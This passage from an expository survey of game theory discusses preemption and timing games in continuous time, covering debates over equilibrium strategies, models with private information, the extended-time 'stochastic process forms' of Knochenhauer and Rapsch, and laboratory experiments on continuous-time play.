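In equilibrium Adele enters at 2/3 and Ben at 2, but these fixed entry points do not form a pair of equilibrium strategies. If Ben will not enter before 2 whatever Adele does, she should wait until 1, which doubles the value of her firm.

Riedel and Steg find this gap in several well-known papers, including Weeds (2000), *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, which was published in a journal in 2002. In its model, two firms compete for a patent whose value fluctuates randomly. Each can pay a fixed cost to start research, which then succeeds at a constant hazard rate, and the first to succeed gets the patent.

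Suppose research costs 25 million dollars and succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per year, with the same volatility and interest rate as in the entry example. A firm without a rival would start when the patent was worth 60 million. In the equilibrium Weeds describes, one firm starts when the patent is worth 31.5 million and the other when it is worth 73.3 million. But if the second firm were certain to wait until 73.3 million, the first would do better to wait until 47.9 million.

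The second firm must also plan to start almost immediately above 31.5 million if the first has not started. In the entry example, Ben must enter with probability 3/2 − 1/Y per round whenever Y is between 2/3 and 2 and Adele is still out. He waits for Y to reach 2 only after she has entered. Once Y reaches 2/3, it rises above 2/3 arbitrarily soon afterwards, so his threat to enter takes effect at once. If Adele hesitates, she gets F, which is no more than L at that point.

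Riedel and Steg make the same criticism of papers by Pawlina and Kort (2006), whose firms have different investment costs, and by Mason and Weeds (2010). The criticism applies to the strategies but not to the thresholds, because Riedel and Steg's own strategies support the same outcomes. Weeds also knew of the difficulty. She refers to Fudenberg and Tirole's extended strategies but says that she will proceed as if the firms used pure ones. Her proof appeals to each firm's wish to preempt the other, but she does not specify a strategy that turns this wish into a threat.

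In her model, both firms can also wait and then start together, later than a firm without a rival would, if the patent's value is volatile enough or research is unlikely enough to succeed. Each holds back because starting would set off a patent race.

### A restriction on pairs of strategies

Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2002) extended Fudenberg and Tirole's method to random payoffs in *Symmetric Equilibrium Strategies in Game Theoretical Real Option Models*, before Riedel and Steg. They wanted to correct the common claim that firms never invest together by mistake. At Y = 1, for example, firms make this mistake a third of the time.

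Riedel and Steg and Thijssen, Huisman and Kort all describe a strategy by a running probability G and a probability a per round, but the two groups define G differently. For Riedel and Steg, each firm is certain to enter at Y = 1 if its rival does not, so each firm's G jumps to 1. For Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, G jumps only to 2/3, the probability that a firm actually enters at that moment, alone or together with its rival.

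This probability depends on both firms. If Ben lowered his probability per round from 1/2 to 1/4, Adele's chance of entering would rise from 2/3 to 0.8. Her G would therefore have to change, even though her own probability per round had not. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort restrict the strategies jointly, allowing only pairs whose jumps match the resulting chances.

Riedel and Steg object that the restriction confuses strategies with outcomes. In their framework, each player chooses freely from a fixed set of strategies, and a separate rule turns the two choices into the probability of each outcome. This is better because testing an equilibrium means changing one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. Under the joint restriction, Ben may not be allowed to change his strategy alone. Riedel and Steg's strategies also apply only until someone enters, so the follower can then make a new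 plan.

Thijssen later wrote that it was unclear how restrictive the 2002 paper's assumptions were. In *Non-Exclusive Real Options and the Principle of Rent-Equalisation* (2006), he describes the rounds explicitly, on a second clock that runs while ordinary time stands still. A firm chooses the levels of demand at which it will start the rounds and its probability of entering in each round. All these versions give the same chances for identical firms, so the disagreement is about the game, not its solution. Riedel and Steg's version still gives payoffs separately for each starting point and is, in Rapsch's terms, a stacked strategic form.

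### Tossing a coin

Many applied papers rule out collisions by assumption. Huisman and colleagues cite Grenadier's 1996 model of property development, in which a coin toss decides who builds first if both developers try at once. Under that rule, both firms in the entry example would, with probability 1, try to enter at Y = 1. Each would expect the average of L and F, or 9.4 million dollars, instead of 6.25 million.

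Huisman and colleagues ask who would toss the coin that decides which firm enters first. The firms can hardly arrange it themselves, because the loser would still want to enter first, and a winner who promised compensation would have no reason to pay once it was in the market. If the firms could make binding agreements, they would have no reason to race, and the winner would enter at 1 instead of 2/3. A coin toss at 2/3 therefore assumes that the firms can coordinate at the moment of entry but not shortly before it.

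Sometimes chance decides which firm moves first. Huisman and colleagues mention two firms that both plan to announce a product at the same computer fair. One happens to have its press conference first, so the other can still postpone its launch after hearing the news. If the press conferences took place at the same hour, neither firm could postpone in response to the other's announcement.

None of this affects the entry example if demand starts below 2/3, because Y then reaches the threshold without jumping over it. At 2/3 the roles are worth the same and the chance of a collision is zero. According to Huisman and colleagues, Weeds avoids the problem by assuming a low enough starting value. Thijssen's 2012 paper likewise excludes upward jumps.

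But news often does arrive in jumps. In another model that Huisman and colleagues describe, a project is either good or bad, and occasional signals tell both firms which is more likely. The first investment reveals the truth, so a follower invests only in a good project. Suppose investment costs 100 million dollars, and a good project brings in 200 million for a leader, 150 million for a follower and 170 million for each firm if they invest together. A bad project brings in nothing. If the probability that the project is good is p, then in millions of dollars

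L = 200p − 100, F = 50p and M = 170p − 100.

Leading is better than following when p exceeds 2/3. Suppose p starts at 1/2 and signals are right 70 percent of the time. One good signal raises p to 0.7, which is above the threshold. L is then 40, F is 35 and M is 19, so each firm invests with probability 0.24 per round, and they collide about 14 percent of the time. In this example, firms that start below the threshold can still collide later, so the model's treatment of ties affects their value from the beginning.

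Preemption may disappear if firms have no means of coordinating. Thijssen finds that, in the only remaining equilibria, one firm invests at the level it would choose if it were sure of leading, while the risk of both investing at the same time deters the other from investing first. He therefore suggests that competition may be weaker in fast-moving markets, where firms have no time to coordinate.

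### Secret progress

So far each firm has known everything about its rival except the result of its randomisation. Huisman and colleagues cite a 1973 result by Harsanyi that makes this randomisation easier to accept. A mixed equilibrium can be the limit of pure equilibria in games where each player has a little private information. Ben may know exactly what he will do at Y = 1, but he appears to Adele to randomise because his choice depends on a small cost she cannot observe.

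Substantial private information changes when firms invest. Weeds cites a model by Lambrecht and Perraudin in which each firm knows only its own investment cost. The firms invest at levels between the one a monopolist would choose and the one at which investment just breaks even.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, drop that model's assumption that a firm's private information never changes. Two firms do research at a constant cost per year. Each firm's invention improves at random times and by random amounts, which its rival does not observe. The race ends when either firm files for a patent.

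A firm learns nothing about its rival except that the rival has not filed yet. Hopenhayn and Squintani construct equilibria in which each firm files once its invention is worth more than a threshold, and the threshold falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably achieved little and is unlikely to file soon. The longer the race lasts, the more likely it is that the rival is just short of the threshold, so a firm becomes willing to file a less valuable invention.

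For example, suppose each invention is worth 1 million dollars at the start. Improvements arrive once a year on average and add 10 million on average, with an exponential distribution. Research costs 6 million a year, the interest rate is 10 percent and the loser gets nothing. (The theorem requires bounded payoffs, but a very high cap would hardly change the numbers.)

A firm with an invention worth v can expect to gain 10 − 6 = 4 million a year by continuing, and it loses 0.1v in interest. Without a rival it would file at v = 40. Late in the race, it has to assume that the rival will file after its next improvement, which adds an expected loss of v a year. The threshold then satisfies

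4 = 0.1v + v,

so v is about 3.6. At the start, the rival's next improvement will take it past the threshold only with probability exp(−(v − 1)/10), which gives a threshold of about 5.4. The threshold therefore falls from 5.4 to 3.6 million dollars during the race.

If the firms could see each other's progress, they would file sooner. Each would know when the rival was about to file and would want to file first, and the rival would anticipate this. In the example, the race would end no later than when the average value of the two inventions passed 3.6 million dollars. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under certain conditions on payoffs, races are shorter on average when progress is public. Secrecy therefore delays the publication of inventions. This delay can benefit the firms, because if the loser's payoff does not depend on how good the winning invention is, even a secret race ends sooner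 than would be best for the two firms together.

Stronger patents can also delay publication. They make the current invention more valuable, but they also raise the value of further improvements. In the example, the late threshold is 3.6 million dollars when the winner gets all of the invention's value and 2.3 million when the winner gets only 80 percent. Stronger patents cause this delay only if research is costly enough relative to developing the invention, which costs nothing in the example.

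Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that each firm has an even chance of winning a tie, which Huisman and colleagues criticise. This assumption is harmless when progress is secret, because two firms almost never file at the same instant. When progress is public, the firms always want to stop together, so the rule might matter more, but the comparison also holds if the firm with the latest improvement can file first.

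Delaney (2019), in *Symmetric equilibrium strategies in game theoretic real option models with incomplete information*, finds that incomplete information can also eliminate the range in which firms preempt each other, even when moving first is an advantage. The firms then invest together or not at all. This happens when a firm loses little by investing together instead of leading alone.

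## Keeping the order of moves within a single instant

Extended mixed strategies assume that firms can play many rounds in one instant. The theory gives the probability that Adele leads, or that both firms enter, but doesn't describe the sequence of rounds that produces either outcome. Rapsch instead gives each round its own time. *Stochastic Process Forms in Vertically Extended Continuous Time* (Knochenhauer and Rapsch, 2025) presents this part of the dissertation separately and almost unchanged. The construction starts from a continuous-time model of chance.

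### One draw and a forest of trees

Since von Neumann and Morgenstern, game theorists have often treated chance as an extra player, called nature, who chooses at random. In a card game, nature may move only once, by shuffling. To produce Brownian motion, nature would have to move at every instant. But in a well-posed game the decision dates are well-ordered, so each date is followed by an interval in which no player's action changes, including nature's. A Brownian path isn't constant over any interval, so nature cannot produce one in such a game.

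Rapsch builds on an idea of John Harsanyi's from the 1960s, in which a single random draw outside the game determines everything that depends on chance. Each possible result of the draw has its own tree, and together the trees form a stochastic decision forest. For example, if demand for a product is random, the draw selects an entire path of demand, and the tree for that path contains every way the firms might act along it.

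A player may not know which tree they are in. In the card game, the forest has one tree for a black card and one for a red card. Adele's decision point occurs in both trees, and Rapsch links the two copies as a single "random move". Rapsch attaches to each random move the events that the player can recognise there. Adele recognises the colour, so she may say different things in the two trees. Ben's decision after hearing "red" also has a copy in each tree, but he doesn't recognise the colour, so he has to make the same guess in both. With random demand, the recognisable events at time t are those in the filtration at t, because the draw settles the whole path of demand at the start but the firms learn about it only gradually.

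The trees need not have the same shape. In one of Rapsch's examples, a player can accept or reject an offer, but one result of the draw rules out accepting a low offer, so the tree for that result lacks that branch.

Randomising needs no special treatment either. A player who tosses a coin bases a decision on a part of the draw that nobody else sees. The probabilities of the draw are part of the players' beliefs, not the rules of the game, so Adele and Ben may disagree about them.

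A stochastic extensive form is a forest with information and choices added. It can model chance in continuous time, such as demand that follows a Brownian motion, but the players can still act only on a well-ordered set of dates.

### Two paths with the same limit

One could move those dates ever closer together. Suppose Adele and Ben are both in a game at time zero, where 1 denotes a player who is still in and 0 one who has stopped. On a grid with steps of length Δ, Adele stops at Δ and Ben at 2Δ, so Ben can see Adele stop before he stops himself.

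As Δ shrinks to zero, both paths approach the same limit, which is 1 at time zero and 0 at every later time. The limit no longer shows that Adele stopped first, even though stopping first may have been valuable to her. It also contains no moment of stopping, because both players are still in at time zero and have already been out for a while at any later time.

### A column of instants

Knochenhauer and Rapsch place a column of further instants above each real time and write each instant as (t, k), where t is the real time and k is the place in the column. The earlier of two instants is the one with the earlier real time or, if the real times are equal, the lower place. Adele now stops at (0, 1) and Ben at (0, 2).

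The column is well-ordered, so every place has a next one, and a player who wants to respond at once can name the place for that response. Some cases need places beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. For example, the dates 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … and then 1 are also well-ordered, and if a sequence of grids squeezes them into one instant, the last date needs a place after all the numbered ones. This place is w, and w + 1, w + 2 and so on follow it. The full column is long enough to hold any well-ordered set of real dates.

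Each column also has an upper end, where nobody can act. In the entry example, demand first reaches 2/3 at a moment τ, but there is no first moment at which it exceeds 2/3, because it does so arbitrarily soon after τ. On the extended time axis, the greatest lower bound of the moments when demand exceeds 2/3 is the upper end of the column above τ. A firm can therefore plan to enter when demand first reaches 2/3, but not when demand first exceeds it.

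Such a long column makes probabilities harder to define. Suppose a breakthrough arrives at a hazard rate of 1 per year, and Adele reacts at place 0 if the arrival time lies in some set V and at place 1 otherwise. At every instant, she can tell whether she has reacted, so her reaction time is a stopping time. But if V is not measurable, the event that she reacts at place 0 has no probability. Knochenhauer and Rapsch therefore let players decide only at "optional times", whose place and real time must both be measurable. An optional time must also stay below some fixed place that has only countably many places beneath it.

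### From grid dates to places in the column

Tilting convergence connects the column with ordinary grids. If the grid dates from a real time t onwards are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a player's action at place k above t is the limit of the player's action on date k as the grid becomes finer. The convergence is called "tilting" because moves that crowd together just after t on the horizontal time axis end up one above the other.

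The limit may not exist. For example, suppose each grid has half the step length of the one before, and a third player, Clara, stops after one step on every second grid and after four steps on the others.

| Player | Stops after | Ordinary limit | Tilting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adele | one step | 1 at time zero, then 0 | stops at place 1 |
| Ben | two steps | 1 at time zero, then 0 | stops at place 2 |
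| Clara | one or four steps, alternately | 1 at time zero, then 0 | none |

Clara stops before Ben on half of the grids and after him on the rest. Any place in the column would either put one of them first, which is right on only half of the grids, or have them stop together, which they never do.

The limit also depends on the grids. Suppose each step contains infinitely many further dates that crowd together before its end. Adele's and Ben's paths are the same as before, but Adele now stops at place w and Ben stops after a second infinite series of places.

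If t is not a grid date, date number 0 falls slightly after t. A limit can then contain information from just after t, so Knochenhauer and Rapsch admit only limits that respect the flow of information. They start with paths of action that change only on fixed, well-ordered dates. They then add all such tilting limits, all ordinary limits and all continuous combinations of two paths, and prove that this gives exactly the paths of action they use in extended time. Simon and Stinchcombe had already kept the order of moves at one instant, but only in games without chance and with finitely many moves.

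### Stopping the clock on an exchange

Rosu had proposed "layered times" in 2006 for a market in which sellers either wait for a better price or sell immediately. Suppose three sellers are waiting, and one sells and leaves at noon. The other two are now in a different game, and waiting costs them money. Continuous time has no next moment after noon at which that game could begin, and starting it a second later would delay them for no reason. Rosu therefore stops the clock, so the other two also play at noon, in a second layer. The clock starts again once nobody wants to trade immediately.

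A layered time, like the later column, pairs a real time with a number. But an outcome can have extra layers only at finitely many times, and only finitely many at each. This suits a market where a new stage starts each time a trader leaves. The theory covers mixed strategies, but Rosu describes them without layers for simplicity, so he doesn't show how traders might randomize repeatedly within a single instant.

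### Games written as processes

Knochenhauer and Rapsch call their model a stochastic process form. An outcome consists of the players' actions and the resulting state at every instant of extended time, for every result of the draw. The state at any instant can depend only on actions up to that instant. Each player has a flow of information about the draw and about past states. A strategy is a function

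s(t, ω, h),

which gives an action for every instant t, every result ω of the draw and every path h of the state, using only the information the player has at t.

In a timing game, the model also lets a player respond to news about chance at the place in the column where it arrives, but to a rival's move only from the next place on. This avoids the problems that arise when players copy or contradict each other at the same instant.

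An information set consists of an optional time, at which a player reconsiders, and all the state processes that the player cannot tell apart up to that time. These sets do not form a tree, so a stochastic process form is not an extensive form. But as in a well-posed extensive form, the strategies must lead to exactly one state process from every point at which a player might reconsider.

An equilibrium also includes players' beliefs about the draw and about which history has occurred. Players update these beliefs by conditional probability, and at every information set considered, no player can gain by unilaterally changing strategy. If all players observe the same things, this equilibrium is a version of subgame-perfect equilibrium.

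The further conditions on strategies in timing games include that a player who is still waiting at the upper end of a column must keep waiting for some time afterwards, however short. This resembles inertia, but it applies only after the player has had the whole column in which to react, so the follower's plan is admissible. If Ben enters at place 0 above year 3, Adele, as the follower, enters at place 1. If both are followers, neither ever enters, because any entries would have to include a first one, and neither player has a reason to make it.

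Under these conditions, Knochenhauer and Rapsch prove that timing games are well-posed for any finite number of players, even if the players have different information about chance and private ways to randomise. Infinitely many moves can take place at one real time, as long as they stay below a fixed place in the column. (They report that the game is well-posed without this bound too, but omit the proof.)

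Rapsch objects to restricting strategies in an extensive form, but this model also restricts them. Knochenhauer and Rapsch accept this, and justify the model on the grounds that its paths of action arise as limits from games in which every complete plan is allowed. The restriction is milder than inertia because it still allows instant reactions. But because of it, extended time does not fully restore the principle that the rules alone determine the strategies.

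### Grabbing the dollar, place by place

Suppose Adele and Ben play grab-the-dollar from time zero, and each grabs with probability 1/2 at every numbered place until somebody has the dollar. Each player needs only one random number between 0 and 1, because its binary digits behave like independent coin tosses. Counting digits from zero, a player grabs at place k if digit k is a 1. If Adele's digits begin 0, 1 and Ben's begin 0, 0, 1, Adele takes the dollar at place 1, before Ben would have grabbed at place 2.

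At any place the players reach, neither grabs with probability 1/4. The game is therefore decided at place k with probability (3/4)(1/4)^k:

| Place | Chance that the game is decided here | Chance that it is still undecided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

All of this happens at time zero. Each of the three possible results has probability 1/3, as with extended mixed strategies, but here the probabilities follow from a list of who did what and when.

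Knochenhauer and Rapsch analyse a version with two currencies and a fluctuating exchange rate, as in Riedel and Steg's example. They add a referee, and if either player grabs before the referee has whistled, both pay a fine. The whistle can come at a random moment, and the players start randomising at place 0 above that moment, without delay.

An equilibrium must also cover the case in which neither player grabs at any numbered place, although this has probability zero. Both then grab at place w, which would normally cost each a dollar. Knochenhauer and Rapsch specify that a first grab at w or later brings neither a reward nor a fine. This matches play on a grid, where players who wait through infinitely many rounds also get nothing.

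They prove that these strategies form an equilibrium even if players can reconsider partway up a column, for example after three rounds without a grab. In Riedel and Steg's model, players cannot revise their plans once the rounds at an instant have begun.

The theorem covers only histories that do not depend on the rival's random number. Ben has to use the same digits in every column, because a strategy with a fresh, independent random number at each real time would not be measurable. So if he departed from his plan in a way that depended on his digits, Adele might infer from his past behaviour what he would do next. Knochenhauer and Rapsch exclude such histories for this reason, and note that earlier models average over the randomness, which hides the problem without solving it.

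They also show that the outcome in this game is a tilting limit of symmetric equilibrium play on finer and finer grids. They do not prove in general that equilibria on grids lead to equilibria in extended time, and they say that such a result would need assumptions about the payoffs.

### Where a race begins

When the referee whistles, grabbing first is suddenly worth more than grabbing second. In the adoption game, which the column handles less well, the leader's advantage starts from zero at T1 and grows gradually.

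On a fine grid, many dates pass after T1 before either firm adopts, and their number grows without limit as the steps shrink, so the chance that either firm has adopted by any given numbered place tends to zero. In the tilting limit on these grids, neither firm adopts in the column above T1, but at every later time one of them already has, so the order of moves is lost again.

Using higher places does not solve this, because a strategy can use only countably many places, and firms that choose among them independently with the same probabilities sometimes choose the same one. Extended mixed strategies avoid such collisions at T1 by taking the limit of the probabilities directly.

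The firms could instead have fixed roles. If Adele plans to adopt at place 0 above T1 and Ben at place 1, neither can gain by changing plan. If Adele hesitates, Ben adopts at the same real time and she gets the follower's payoff, which at T1 equals the leader's. In ordinary continuous time, Ben's planned adoption had to come slightly later, so the plans formed only an approximate equilibrium. But the choice of who goes first still has to come from outside the game.

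### Differential games in outline

Knochenhauer and Rapsch only translate stochastic differential games into their framework, letting the usual kind of equation govern the state at each place in the column. The result is a well-posed stochastic process form if the equation has a unique solution for given actions and every permitted combination of strategies leads to exactly one state process.

The last condition assumes most of what one would like to prove, so anyone modeling the fishing firms this way must still find a set of feedback rules that satisfies it. Knochenhauer and Rapsch do not work out an example or prove that an equilibrium exists, and they leave a detailed case study to future research. They suggest that the usual value equations could fit in, because a player who reconsiders at an optional time faces the same kind of problem as one who starts from the current state.

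The weak formulation, in which the players' actions change the probability of each path, fits less well. One can often translate such a game into the usual form. When one cannot, the set of possible chance events may depend on the players' strategies, whereas a decision forest requires a draw that does not. Fixing the set of paths in advance and letting players choose probabilities for them avoids this problem. But those paths include the players' own actions, so each player would in effect be choosing a belief about their own behaviour.

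### One plan, or one for every subgame

Rapsch objects mainly that Riedel and Steg's strategies contain a separate plan for every subgame. Riedel and Steg require these plans to agree, which Rapsch sees as a remedy for a problem that their formalism creates. In Rapsch's view, a strategy should be a single plan, and a subgame should be a point at which a player can revise it.

In the stochastic process form, Adele can plan to enter whenever demand is at least 2/3. If she fails to enter and demand falls to 0.6, she waits until it is back at 2/3. The same plan covers this new subgame, so she doesn't need a second one that has to be consistent with the first.

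The other objection is that Riedel and Steg assign payoffs directly to pairs of strategies, without saying what the players do. Rapsch expects assigning payoffs this way to become even harder with more than two players. Suppose Clara joins, and each of the three stops with probability 1/2 per round. Seven groups could be the first to stop (one player, two players or all three), each with probability 1/7. But if Adele stops alone first, Ben and Clara may still race to be second at the same real time, and a formula for the payoffs has to include that race, which begins at the next place in extended time.

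Despite these good reasons to want the larger model, Riedel and Steg's works at least as well in most applications. For two firms, their strategies are easy to calculate, and their existence theorem covers a class of random payoffs, while Knochenhauer and Rapsch construct an equilibrium only for grab-the-dollar. Riedel and Steg's model also covers the threshold at which a race begins, where most firms in the entry example would meet. An economist who wants to know when two firms enter, and how often they collide, can therefore keep using Riedel and Steg's model. The stochastic process form is more useful if there are more players, if they can change their minds between rounds, or if it matters who saw what before moving.

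## Laboratory tests of continuous-time play

In the first adoption game, the firms could wait for the better date in continuous time but not on any discrete time grid, however fine. Economists have had students play similar games in computer laboratories to see whether people wait and how much their reaction time matters.

### Cooperation on finer grids

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Each student earned 10 points, worth 5 cents apiece, if both cooperated for the whole minute, and y points if both defected. If only one defected, that student earned x and the other nothing. In the continuous version, 38 students could switch actions at any moment and saw their partner's switches almost at once. Another 30 students made a single decision per minute, and four further sessions divided the minute into eight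 steps. Everyone met a new partner each minute.

The table gives the share of time that the median pair spent in mutual cooperation, once the students had some practice:

| x | y | One decision | Eight steps | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0% | 75% | 93% |
| 18 | 4 | 0% | 50% | 89% |
| 14 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 18 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 81% |

In the continuous version, most pairs that did not cooperate from the start began cooperating within about three seconds. When one player finally stopped cooperating, it was usually in the last three seconds, and the other stopped about 0.6 seconds later.

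Three more sessions, with x = 18 and y = 4, varied the number of steps from 2 to 60. Cooperation never developed with two or four steps, but with 60 it came close to its level in continuous time. In an exact equilibrium, both players would defect throughout, whatever the number of steps.

Friedman and Oprea explain the pattern by approximate equilibrium. Let τ be the time a player needs to react, as a share of the game. A player who cooperates until the partner defects loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with the best possible plan. With x = 18 and y = 4, that is 1.5 points on the grid of eight steps but only 0.2 points on the grid of 60. For one family of approximate equilibria, they predict a median cooperation rate of

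1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y),

or zero if this is negative. The formula gives 47 percent for eight steps and 93 percent for 60, and the later sessions followed it closely. But Friedman and Oprea chose this family because it resembled what students had done in the first sessions. Other approximate equilibria of the same game predict much less cooperation.

### Stopping the clock

With any fixed lag, even one of 0.6 seconds, the only exact equilibrium outcome is still defection throughout, so the experiment did not test the theory of instant reactions. Calford and Oprea removed the lag by stopping the game's clock for five seconds whenever a player moved. A rival who responded during the pause moved at the same game time.

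Calford (2016), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the joint paper, describes the design. The experiment involved 274 students at the University of British Columbia, who played 30 rounds each with changing partners. Two players choose when to enter a market. If the game runs from time 0 to time 1 and both enter at t, each earns

120(1 − t) − 100(1 − t)²

points. That is 20 points if they enter at the start and 36 points at t = 0.4, the best joint date. But a player who enters first earns extra until the rival follows. In the discrete version, with steps of four seconds, a player who enters one step before 0.4 gets 62 points, and a rival who follows at the next step gets 32.

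The theory makes a different prediction for each kind of time:

- On the grid, both players enter at the start, because every later agreement unravels.
- With the clock stopped, nobody can get ahead of a rival who responds at once, so joint entry at any date from 0 to 0.4 is an equilibrium. Simon and Stinchcombe's dominance argument selects 0.4.
- With any reaction lag, however short, both players enter at the start, as on the grid.

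Nearly all students entered at the start in the grid version but waited until about 0.4 in the version where the clock stopped. In both versions, over 95 percent of those who had not moved first followed at the first opportunity, so they seem to have understood the game.

Calford and Oprea then let the clock run on after the first entry. Students needed about half a second to react, so the length of the game determined how much the lag mattered. The third column below gives what a player would gain by entering one reaction lag before an agreed date of 0.4:

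| Length of game | Lag as a share of the game | Gain from jumping ahead (points) | Median entry time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | 20 | 0.02 |
| 60 seconds | 0.8% | 3.3 | 0.19 |
| 280 seconds | 0.2% | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 60 seconds, clock stops | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

(The medians correct for the fact that the first entry hides how long the other player would have waited.)

In exact equilibrium the first three medians should all be zero, because the argument for immediate entry does not depend on the size of the lag. Entry times should jump only when the lag disappears. Instead they rose steadily as the lag shrank, and in the longest game the median student waited about a minute and a half.

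Inexperience is not a good explanation. The students who played the 280-second game also played the 10-second one, where they entered almost immediately, so they knew how to preempt a rival. Entry times also did not drift towards zero over the session in the 60-second or 280-second games. However, the students played the 280-second game only nine times.

The result is compatible with approximate equilibrium, since students might ignore a gain of 0.7 points. But once the lag is short enough, approximate equilibrium permits any entry date from 0 to 0.4, so it doesn't explain why the median was 0.19 in one game and 0.33 in another.

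### Not knowing the rival's plan

Calford and Oprea's explanation is strategic uncertainty, meaning that students with a new partner do not know the partner's plan, although equilibrium assumes they do.

Suppose a student is 12 seconds into the 60-second game and thinks the rival is equally likely to enter now or to wait until second 24, the best joint date. Anyone who gets left behind follows as fast as possible. The payoffs in points are then:

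| | Rival waits | Rival enters now | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter now | 35.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| Wait | 36.0 | 31.6 | 33.8 |

Waiting is better on average until second 12, when entering becomes better. That is 0.20 of the way through the game, close to the observed median of 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.31 for the 280-second game, while in the 10-second game entering is better from the start. A shorter lag makes waiting less risky, because a student who waits too long loses less.

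Even odds are a rather arbitrary belief, so Calford and Oprea also consider rules that don't use probabilities. The best-fitting is minimax regret, which selects the entry time with the smallest worst-case regret. A student who enters at second 12 may find that the rival would have waited until second 24, and regret by about 3.7 points not having entered just before second 24. If the rival instead enters just before second 12, the student regrets not having entered sooner, also by about 3.7 points. Entering earlier would increase the first regret, and entering later would increase the second.

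This rule may also explain why practice changed so little. A student who always enters at second 12 never finds out how much longer the rivals would have waited, so the first regret persists.

In further sessions, Calford and Oprea reduced the reward for entering first. On the grid, exact equilibrium still requires immediate entry, whereas the regret rule predicts entry at 0.2, which is about when the median student entered. With the clock stopped, the rule predicts that the smaller reward will not change entry times, and entry stayed at about 0.4.

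This is better evidence than the fit to the main sessions, but not a clean test. Calford and Oprea settled on the rule after seeing their main results, and had designed the extra sessions to test approximate equilibrium, which makes similar but less precise predictions. They also show that the rule fits the times when cooperation ended in Friedman and Oprea's sessions with 2 to 60 steps. Friedman and Oprea's own formula fits those sessions too, so the prisoner's dilemma results can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

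### Racing to invest

Equilibrium theory does better in two experiments where players know their own costs but not their rivals'.

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, gave 72 students an investment opportunity whose value moved up or down by 3 percent five times a second, with a slight upward trend. The opportunity could vanish at any moment. Each student had a private investment cost between 50 and 80 points. Students first played alone, then in groups of three in which the first to invest received the value minus their cost and the others got nothing.

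The experiment used two settings for the random process. A student with a cost of 60 who plays alone should invest when the value reaches 90 in one setting and 108 in the other. In equilibrium, a student with the same cost and two rivals invests at slightly below 67 in both settings, because the risk that a rival will invest first outweighs the prospect of a higher value.

Across all costs, the median student playing alone invested at about 80 in the first setting and 87 in the second. With rivals, the median was 66 or 67 in both settings. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the races, and the student with the highest cost won less than 5 percent.

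The theory also predicts that students with higher costs accept smaller profits, about one point less for every three points of additional cost. The evidence for this is weaker, and Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) call the support "more qualified" in the published version. Many students seem to have added the same margin to any cost. They had little reason to do otherwise, because the best constant margin earns only about a cent less per round than the equilibrium rule.

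Students did not find out when their rivals had tried to invest until the round was over. This makes the race much like a sealed-bid auction, in which nobody can respond to anyone else. It also has no follower who can enter later and no penalty for investing at the same time. The experiment supports the idea that competition destroys the value of waiting, but it therefore does not test the extended mixed strategies, which concern the risk that rivals invest at the same time.

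### Holding out in a crowded market

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, had 190 students play 20 rounds of a market exit game. Two firms each earn 100 points a second while they share the market, and once one exits, the other earns 400 a second. Each firm also has a private cost per second, drawn from 95 to 405 in half the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the others. Each second, the round has a 1 percent chance of ending, which has the same effect as discounting.

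A firm whose cost is below 100 makes a profit even in a shared market, so it never leaves. Because a rival might be such a firm, there is only one symmetric equilibrium, in which firms with higher costs leave sooner. A firm with a cost of 250 should leave after about 30 seconds when costs come from the narrow range and 23 seconds when they come from the wide one. It leaves sooner with the wide range because its rival has a 14 percent chance of never leaving, compared with 2 percent with the narrow range.

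In those of the last ten rounds that lasted long enough to test the prediction, the firm with the higher cost left first 76 percent of the time and the other firm 18 percent. The rest ended before either firm left. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and fights were shorter with the wide range, as predicted. Results did not differ significantly between students who paid the cost as a loss while in the market and those who gave up an equal gain outside it.

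When costs are private, equilibrium predicts that the keener player will tend to stay in longer, and students behaved this way. The mixed equilibrium with full information oddly predicts the opposite. Equilibrium also seems to predict behaviour less accurately when players know each other's payoffs. Oprea and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment with three fully informed players, in which the player who was predicted to give in did so only 41 percent of the time.

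The exit game may also be easier for people than the entry game with a short lag. A firm deciding whether to leave only has to weigh its losses against the chance that the rival will leave first. To enter at the start of the 280-second game, a student would have to follow a long chain of reasoning about who would preempt whom, and trust the rival to follow it too.

### What the software settles in advance

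Experiments can show which model predicts behaviour but not which definition of a strategy is coherent, because the computer processes the students' key presses in some order and produces exactly one outcome, whatever they plan. For example, if two students both use the follower's plan, neither enters before the program ends the round, so experimenters never observe the plan's other outcomes.

The five-second pause also fixes the order of moves within an instant, since the response comes after the first entry but has the same game time. According to Calford, Simon and Stinchcombe's limits of grids and Bergin and Macleod's limits of inertial strategies give the same equilibria for the entry game. The students' choice of 0.4 therefore supports a prediction that the two theories share and gives no reason to prefer either.

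A race that starts when leading is already worth more than following would be a more informative test of extended mixed strategies, because they predict how often two identical players will move at the same moment, which an experimenter could count.
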